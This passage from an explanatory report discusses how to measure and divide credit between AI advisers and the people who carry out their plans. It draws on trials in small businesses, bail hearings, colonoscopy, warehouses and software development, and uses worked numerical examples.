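This trial also tested only one type of executor, in this case novices. Language models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so the advice may have been better than the results suggest. Experienced laboratory workers might have got more out of the same models, or might have needed them less. Results from novices alone can't show whether the advice or the execution held people back. Developers have also released far more capable models since mid-2025, so the completion rates are weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current one.

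### The same adviser in different hands

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in Kenya. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 small business owners access to an adviser built on GPT-4. Owners described a problem on WhatsApp and received three to five suggestions. Another 318 owners received links to business training guides, which the researchers expected to have little effect. The reference plan was therefore roughly what the owners would have done anyway.

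On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. After it became available, monthly profits averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings in the group that had it and 25,699 in the other. But the effect differed with how well the business had been doing before the trial. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10 percent worse than those without. Among the stronger half, those with the adviser may have done over 15 percent better. The loss for the weaker half and the gap between the halves remained significant after a correction for testing several things at once, but the gain for the stronger half did not.

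The two halves make it possible to fill in all four cells. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a weaker owner earns $100 a month without the adviser and a stronger one $200, and apply the percentages from Kenya:

| | Weaker owner | Stronger owner |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adviser | $100 | $200 |
| With the adviser | $90 | $230 |

The adviser costs the weaker owner $10 a month and earns the stronger one $30, so its Shapley value is the average, a gain of $10. A weaker owner who subscribed because of that figure would expect to gain $10 a month but would lose $10. A developer who compared two advisers by their Shapley values would not notice that one was harming half its users. The interaction is $40, four times the planner's credit, and it contains the most useful information in the table, which is who should have the adviser.

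The figure would also change with the mix of customers. With the same adviser, the average gain would be $20 if three quarters of subscribers were stronger owners and zero if three quarters were weaker owners. A single credit figure for a planner is meaningful only with a description of the people who carry out its plans.

The stronger owner's Shapley value in this example is $120, but it may reflect her location or savings as well as her skill, because thriving businesses were not randomly assigned.

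Stronger and weaker owners seem to have differed in which advice they chose to carry out, which may explain the split. Otis and colleagues found little sign that stronger owners asked better questions and so received better advice. Both groups used the adviser heavily. Weaker owners who used it sent an average of about 19 messages each, and stronger owners about 16, and the questions and answers covered similar topics. The researchers suggest that the adviser gave both good ideas, such as adding a product that customers wanted, and bad ones, such as simply cutting prices, and that stronger owners were better at choosing among them. If so, rejecting the bad advice was part of the stronger owners' contribution.

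The evidence for this comes from the owners' descriptions of what they changed. Access to the adviser raised the share of weaker owners who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41 to 53 percent, while the share of stronger owners changed little. But 55 percent of stronger owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, so these measures cannot be harmful in themselves. Perhaps they suited some businesses and not others, or the weaker owners carried them out badly. The experiment did not randomly assign which suggestions owners followed, so the explanation is less secure than the effects on profit. A follow-up trial could test it by having a strong owner, or a second program, choose among the suggestions for a randomly selected group of weaker owners.

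When planners and executors are both software, researchers can pair each planner with different executors at much lower cost. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had language models propose ideas for training other models and write the code to test them. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out its own ideas, 84 percent produced a valid result on one research problem and 90 percent on another. When GPT-5 carried out the same ideas, the rates were 42 and 78 percent. On the first problem, a developer who saw only GPT-5's attempts would have thought most of Claude's ideas could not be carried out.

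GPT-5 also carried out its own ideas, which fills a third cell. The fourth cell, where Claude would carry out GPT-5's ideas, is empty. Without it, nobody can distinguish a main effect of the executor (Claude is the better programmer) from an interaction (each model works best from its own ideas).

The models could also learn from results, unlike the AI planner in the human trial. After several rounds in which the models proposed ideas and received the results, their best method on the first problem reached 69.4 percent accuracy, slightly above the 68.8 percent of the best student in a graduate class with the same assignment. On the second problem, the best human solution was still about nine times as fast as the models' best. At the hours and pay in the trial by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 400 projects with human executors would take about 41,000 hours of work and cost more than $1 million, not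 counting computing and reviews.

### The planner without the person

Some decisions need so little carrying out that a program could make them alone. For these, researchers can also ask how the program would do without a person, which they can't ask in the shop, where a plan earns nothing until somebody acts on it. The bail trial in Dane County compared a judge deciding alone with a judge given a computed recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can also learn something from such a trial about a third system, in which the recommendation automatically becomes the decision.

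They judge all three by one standard. A decision is wrong if it demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without bail, or releases without bail someone who then misses a court date or commits a crime. The comparison rests on four assumptions:

- Chance decides at which hearings the judge sees the recommendation, at least among cases with the same recorded facts.
- Every kind of case could have ended up in either group.
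- The recommendation affects what an arrested person does only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge mentioned it in court and the person behaved differently as a result.
- Seeing a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later cases.

The design of the trial guarantees the first two. It does not require the judge's decisions to be random or to depend only on recorded facts. This matters because judges react to things in the courtroom that are not recorded.

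To evaluate the third system, the researchers use the program's recommendations, which exist for every case, whether or not the judge saw them. Where the judge and the program agree, replacing one with the other changes nothing. The two kinds of disagreement need separate treatment. In about 207 of every 1,000 cases that the judge decided alone, the program would have recommended cash bail and the judge would have released the person without it. The outcomes of these releases are known. Suppose a fifth of these people, or 41, got into trouble. The program would have been right about those 41 and wrong about the other 166, so it would have made 125 more mistakes than the judge.

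In another 94 cases or so, the judge demanded cash and the program would have released the person without it. Nobody knows what those people would have done if released without it. The program could have been right about all of them, wrong about all of them, or anywhere in between, so on its own it would make between 31 and 219 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the judge. The whole range is above zero, so the judge is better in this example. Such a range gets narrower as the judge and the program agree more often about whom to release.

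The actual data covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge was not significantly more accurate with the recommendation than without it, so the planner's difference reward was indistinguishable from zero. The program alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, an older open language model, and it was also harsher than the judge.

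Whether the judge or the program does better depends partly on the weight given to each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better than the program only if an unnecessary demand for cash counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent crime, a weight of 0.35 is enough. The program was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried. They found the recommendation worth showing only in a small group of cases with many risk factors. Showing it only in those cases would have lowered the judge's rate of mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

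The researchers treat these figures as an illustration of the method because they come from interim data. The figures also cover only one county's judge and one simple formula. They fill that judge's column in the four-cell table, but the column for another judge, who might ignore the recommendation or follow it every time, is empty.

### People who change during the trial

The assumption that one case does not affect the next is the hardest to defend when people use an AI system every day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they use it. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no effect of one case on the next, but the researchers acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect one.

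Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of assistance at a given time. With invented success rates for the shop in the twelfth month of a trial, they can be read off a short table:

| Owner's history | Success in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI plan | 0.40 |
| Gets it for the first time in month 12 | 0.80 |
| Has had it every month | 0.75 |
| Had it for 11 months, then lost it | 0.30 |

The immediate effect, which compares the second row with the first, is 0.40. The habituation effect, which compares the third with the second, is −0.05, perhaps because owners have stopped checking whether the advice suits their shop. These two effects add up to the global effect of 0.35, which compares always having the planner with never having it. The skilling effect, which compares the last row with the first, is −0.10 because owners who relied on the planner have become worse at planning for themselves.

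Each of these effects could serve as the planner's difference reward, but they measure different things. An owner deciding whether to subscribe permanently needs to know the global effect, while a one-month trial measures only the immediate effect. The test described earlier, in which a software company switches its planner off for some subscribers, compares the third row with the fourth. It gives 0.45, which is more than the global effect because the test credits the planner for subscribers' dependence on it.

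The signs of the effects can also suggest what to fix. If assistance does harm at first but helps later, people probably need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, they may have begun to accept everything it suggests, or to ignore it all. Researchers can't tell which from the numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well.

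To measure all four effects, they propose a design with four kinds of participants: those who always have assistance, those who never have it, those who start using it at different times, and those who begin with it and lose it at different times. They call this a stepped double wedge, because a chart of who has assistance when shows one staircase of people starting and another of people stopping. The trials by Hong and colleagues and in Kenya had only the first two kinds. Comparing just those two groups measures the global effect efficiently, but it cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation or show what happens when people lose access.

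Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether a person gets assistance, as in Dane County. This design can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Suppose an AI system is right 80 percent of the time, and a person follows right and wrong recommendations equally readily. At first, seeing a recommendation raises her chance of agreeing with it by 10 percentage points, and long, constant use adds another 20. Each extra point of agreement makes her decisions 0.6 points more accurate, since it helps in the 80 percent of cases where the system is right and hurts in the other 20 percent. The full 30-point increase from constant assistance would therefore make her decisions 18 points more accurate.

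In a trial that gives her recommendations in a random half of her cases, she builds up only half of the habit, so the measured effect is 0.6 × (10 + 10) = 12 points, a third too low. A trial can also overstate the benefit of a system that is usually right. If people grow tired of the system's false alarms and start ignoring it, they will do so less in a trial that assists them in only half of their cases, because they see fewer false alarms than in normal use.

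Avoiding this error requires many participants, because each person follows a single schedule and only some schedules contribute to any one comparison. In simulations where people agreed with the AI system more over time, the new design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with more than about 175 decision-makers if habituation was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. A hospital with 30 doctors might do better with case-by-case assignment, despite its bias, or with a design that gives half of the doctors constant assistance and the other half none.

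The method also assumes that people do not influence one another, and that the program gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models do not fit this description, because their advice depends on what the user writes and can adapt to the user over time. After 11 months, the shop owner's AI plan may reflect what she has told the planner about her customers and which suggestions she ignored. An owner who subscribes in month 12 gets a plan without that history. Comparing the two owners would then measure changes in the planner as well as in the first owner, who supplied some of what the planner learned.

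## Work records and people's own accounts

Trials with people are slow and expensive, but a company that sells an AI planner already has records of which suggestions people followed and what happened next. It can also ask people how much the planner helped. Neither kind of evidence involves random assignment, so crediting the planner requires some other argument about what would have happened without it.

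### Why the plans people follow look good

The simplest way to use records is to compare the months when owners followed the AI plan with the months when they overrode it. Suppose 100 experienced owners subscribe for one month each. Eighty have an ordinary month, in which either the AI plan or their own would succeed 90 percent of the time. The other 20 have a difficult month, perhaps because roadworks keep customers away, and either plan would succeed 40 percent of the time. The owners follow the AI plan in ordinary months and their own plan in difficult ones.

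| What the owner did | Months | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI plan | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Overrode it | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Owners who followed the plan succeeded more than twice as often, although the plan didn't change anyone's outcome. The gap came entirely from differences in how hard the months were.

Now suppose the AI plan would have cut the success rate in the difficult months from 40 to 20 percent. The records would look the same, because no owner followed the plan in a difficult month. The overrides would have saved four successes but would still look like mistakes in the company's figures.

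An analyst who knew which months were difficult could try comparing only those months. In this example there is nothing to compare, since all 20 owners overrode the plan. In real records a few owners would probably have followed it anyway, but they may be the ones who had the least trouble. Adjusting for recorded facts such as location and season only partly helps, because owners often override a plan for reasons nobody wrote down, such as a rumour about a rival shop. The opposite error can also occur if owners override only when they spot an unusually good opportunity, which makes a useful plan look worse than their own ideas.

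### Doses for sepsis

The AI Clinician, a 2018 program, suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the program's developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. The program sorts each block into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

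The program tended to suggest less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, survival was highest among patients whose doses were closest to the suggestions, and outcomes got worse as the gap grew. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* describes this as lower mortality when prescribers "followed" the program. It concludes that dosing of this kind "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes.

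But the doctors in these records never saw the suggestions, because the developers built the program from records of past care. A doctor "followed" the program only by happening to give a similar dose. Suppose the dose has no effect on survival. Ninety moderately ill patients get an ordinary dose and 10 percent of them die, while ten severely ill patients get four times as much and half of them die. A program that suggested the ordinary dose for everybody would appear to save lives, because mortality would be 10 percent where the doctor's dose matched the suggestion and 50 percent where it did not. Sorting patients into 750 states reduces this problem, but two patients in the same state can still differ in ways that a doctor sees at the bedside and the record omits.

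In this example, the survival pattern cannot show that the AI Clinician's doses are good, but that does not prove they are bad. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that programs of this type still face a "severe evaluation challenge", both in judging treatments during training and in judging the finished program. Agreement with doctors cannot serve as the test instead, because, as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out, a program meant to improve on normal care has to depart from it. The same paper discusses the objection that sepsis has no agreed right answer to compare a dose with.

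Later studies of the AI Clinician examined its safety and its influence on doctors. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards and assessed the program against them. Another experiment tested how the suggestions affected doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios, and the 2025 study of safety in intensive care gave doctors safe and unsafe suggestions in a physical simulation. These experiments can show how doctors respond to the advice, but crediting the program with saving lives would also require knowing how the changed doses affect patients. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a recent review, describes most AI models for intensive care as still in development or validation, with limited use on patients in prospective studies.

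### Departures in a warehouse

Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, get instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages and that these departures slowed packing. They distinguish two reasons for departing. In an information deviation, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit the box only in one awkward arrangement.

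Credit depends on why the worker deviated from the plan. A worker deserves credit for an information deviation that improves the result. One could blame a complexity deviation on the worker for not following the plan, or on the planner for writing a plan that people struggle to follow. The record may be identical for both kinds of deviation, showing only that the worker took a larger box.

Sun and colleagues addressed this with a new planning algorithm that predicts for which packages workers will switch to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm lowered the rate of switching from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and the average packing time by 4.5 percent. The 4.5 percent reduction is a difference reward for the new algorithm, with the old one as the reference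 plan and the same workforce as the executor.

The experiment does not show how much time each departure adds. The new algorithm prevented 5.7 switches per 100 targeted packages. If these accounted for the whole 4.5 percent saving, each would have saved 79 percent (4.5 / 5.7) of the average packing time for a targeted package. That seems too much for changing a box, so the new instructions probably also saved time on packages where the worker would have followed the old ones.

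Measuring the value of an override requires randomizing whether it takes effect, once the person has decided to make it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this with price changes for 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the changes people proposed and let others take effect. People had similar reasons for both sets of proposals, so the comparison avoids the error in the example of the 100 owners. To limit the risk to the business, the experiment covered only proposals that an algorithm predicted would do worse than the rest, so it cannot measure the value of people's best overrides.

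When researchers can't randomize, they can sometimes use differences in when firms adopt AI to estimate its effects. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Because firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at other firms over the same period. This assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools, which might be false if firms tend to buy AI tools just as they start to expand.

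Chen and Stratton found that AI tools raised coding productivity but that only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, the reason was a bottleneck in code review, where colleagues check new code before it goes into use. Reviews took longer, and more code needed revision. A tool would therefore get more credit for the code it helped write than for the software the firm finished.

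### Decisions as information

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat a person's recorded decisions as a signal and calculate how much an ideal decision maker could gain from it. This decision maker knows from past cases how often each combination of signals occurs with each outcome, and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. The method avoids the question of what the person would have done differently.

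Suppose the AI system and the shop's owner independently predict which of 100 new products will sell. The shop scores one point each time it stocks a product that sells or leaves out one that wouldn't.

| AI system predicts | Owner predicts | Products | Number that sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will sell | Will sell | 40 | 36 |
| Will sell | Won't sell | 10 | 2 |
| Won't sell | Will sell | 10 | 3 |
| Won't sell | Won't sell | 40 | 4 |

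Without any predictions, the best choice is to stock nothing, which is right for the 55 products that don't sell. An ideal decision maker who sees only the AI system's predictions stocks the 50 products it favours and is right 81 times. One who sees only the owner's predictions is right 83 times. With both sets, the best choice is to stock only the 40 products that both favour, which is right 87 times. The general formula is:

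added value of a signal = best payoff with the existing decisions and the signal − best payoff with the existing decisions alone

The owner's predictions therefore add 6 points to the AI system's (87 − 81), and the AI system's predictions add 4 points to hers (87 − 83).

Guo and colleagues applied this to a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (fakes made with AI). An AI model's predictions contained about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. Judgments made after seeing the model's predictions contained only about 30 percent, so people left much of the model's information unused. For chest X-rays, by contrast, a comparison of radiologists' reports with each of five AI models found that both sources had information the other lacked.

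The measure can also help to choose which model people should work with. In an experiment with 421 people estimating house prices, Guo and colleagues compared two models with almost the same accuracy. One could add more to people's own estimates because it used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, against 6.0 for the other model. When the researchers also highlighted the facts that gave each model information people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

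These values measure what somebody could learn from a decision, not what the decision caused. An owner who got every prediction wrong would be as valuable to the ideal decision maker as one who got every prediction right, because the ideal decision maker would reverse the wrong predictions. But if that owner acted on her own predictions, she would fill the shop with goods nobody wanted.

The method needs no simulated person because the fact being predicted does not depend on the decision. A video is genuine or fake whatever anyone says about it, so an analyst can work out afterwards what every possible answer would have scored. But the shop owner's actions help produce the month's result. To score the choice between the AI plan and the holiday discount in the same way, the analyst would already need to know how the month would have gone under each, which is what the analyst was trying to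 find out.

### Who introduced each requirement

CoTrace, another method that works from records, analyses logs of people working with AI systems to trace how a goal took shape in conversation. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built it in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*. It uses language models to break each goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check separately, such as that a travel itinerary include a rest stop after lunch. It then identifies who created, revised or deleted each requirement and whether an earlier remark by the other party prompted the change. Each remark gets a score for its influence on a requirement, and a party's contribution is the sum of the scores for its remarks.

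Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75 to 89 percent of the work of shaping goals, and the AI systems did nearly all the work of carrying them out, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the shop. But the AI systems' share of the shaping rose as the goals became more specific. People set the overall direction, and the AI systems supplied details such as technical constraints and checks. The AI systems also indirectly influenced requirements that came from users. In a sample of 30 such requirements, this most often happened when seeing a draft by the AI system made the user think of something to add or change.

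In the shop, CoTrace would probably attribute four requirements to the planner: the bundles, the texts, the markdowns and the earlier opening. It would credit the owner with narrowing the texts to customers she knew by name and reducing the markdowns, if she mentioned these changes in the chat. The scores would usefully show whose ideas went into the month's work, but they would be the same whether profit rose or fell. The planner would also get full credit for the bundles even if the owner had been about to suggest them herself.

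In simulated conversations, Kim and colleagues found that the number of requirements barely correlated with the quality of the finished work. The AI system's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent when the simulated user gave only vague hints. If a fee depended on such a score, an owner could lower the planner's share by dictating trivial details. Kim and colleagues describe the scores as estimates for analysis, not measures of responsibility or quality.

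### Believing that AI saved time

A trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows how wrong people can be when asked how much an AI system helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list tasks they planned to do on software projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of the 246 tasks.

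The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. After the study, they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by nearly 40 percent. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

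AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR tried to update the measurement, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The second experiment also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which probably made recruitment harder.

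Some of the 57 developers who did take part held work back. In a survey, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer did not finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves nothing on six of them but halves the time for the other four. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 80. If the developer does not submit those four tasks, the measured saving is zero.

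Tasks with AI took an estimated 18 percent less time among developers who had been in the first study and 4 percent less among new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) considers them unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Random assignment worked as intended for the tasks developers submitted, but it could not provide a comparison for the work they refused to do without AI.

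A more recent design uses an older AI system as the comparison, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This design measures what the newer model adds to the older one, not what either adds to a person working alone.

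Self-reports also depend on which work people have in mind. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both answers can be true. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours with AI on a report and a dashboard that would have taken 10 and 20 hours without it. The researcher did these tasks three times as fast, but without AI would have spent the ten hours on the report and skipped the dashboard. If the dashboard is worth half as much as the report, the researcher produced 1.5 times as much value with AI.

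METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Records and self-reports together can support a more careful estimate. METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic in 2026, studying test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment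 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The 80 percent is a share of a total, like the planner's 42 percent under the Shapley value. If AI assistance also helped Anthropic's staff make better use of extra computing power, part of the acceleration came from combining the two, and the share would depend on which of them gets credit for that part.

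### When the person alone changes

Comparing people's work with and without AI also assumes that getting used to AI doesn't change how they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Once introduced, the software was on some days and off on others. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

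| Period | AI in use during the procedure | Procedures | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Whether the software gets credit for better detection depends on the comparison. Detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in procedures without AI during the same period, but 3.1 points lower than in the doctors' earlier work. Either difference could be due to chance, but the drop from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in unaided work was statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline may have led randomized trials to overstate the benefits of such software, since the doctors who worked without AI in those trials had often been using it in other cases.

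The drop may have causes other than loss of skill. Soon after the centres introduced the software, Poland suspended a screening programme, and this allowed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the mix of patients changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season may have contributed.

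A later study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before the period, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent after it, with no significant change.

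Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after the AI was removed. The software therefore added 7.6 points compared with their earlier work but only 3.2 compared with their later work. The doctors may have improved with practice, since the last period began well over a year after the first, and their patients were also somewhat different by then. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss.

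The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less attentive while they have regular access to AI and recover after that access ends. If so, a company that briefly switched off its planner to measure the planner's value would be testing users when their own performance was weakest.

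### How people divide the credit

People also judge how much of the work was theirs. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan trips with an AI system, then rate their own and the system's contributions from 1 to 5 before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. On average, participants lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points and raised the system's by 0.5. Nine of the ten said the analysis showed them something they had not noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

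The study had only ten participants, all frequent AI users, and some of them may simply have moved their ratings towards the scores on the screen. It also compared their opinions with CoTrace's scores, not with a measure of what would have happened without the AI system. The new ratings may therefore match the record of the conversation more closely without better reflecting what either party caused.

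Unlike the Shapley value, participants' ratings did not divide a fixed total. When participants took 1.8 points from themselves, they gave only 0.5 to the AI system. This is partly because the survey asked about each party separately, so participants could answer that both had done a lot or that neither had done much. In that respect, the ratings resemble difference rewards, which also need not add up to the whole.

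People who agree on who did what may still disagree on what it is worth. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two other students had used AI for an assignment. Using CoTrace, the reviewers identified broadly similar patterns of use. But one reviewer then gave one of the students a mark of 0, while the other kept that student's original mark of 100.

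To test directly whether people follow a formula, a researcher could show them the four success rates in the four-cell table and ask them to divide the gain of 0.60 between the planner and the owner. The Shapley value gives the planner 0.25, putting the planner first gives it 0.10, putting the owner first gives it 0.40, and an equal split gives it 0.30. The researcher could then change one rate at a time to see which comparisons people use. For example, if their answers stayed the same when only the average shopkeeper's results changed, they would be ignoring the reference executor.
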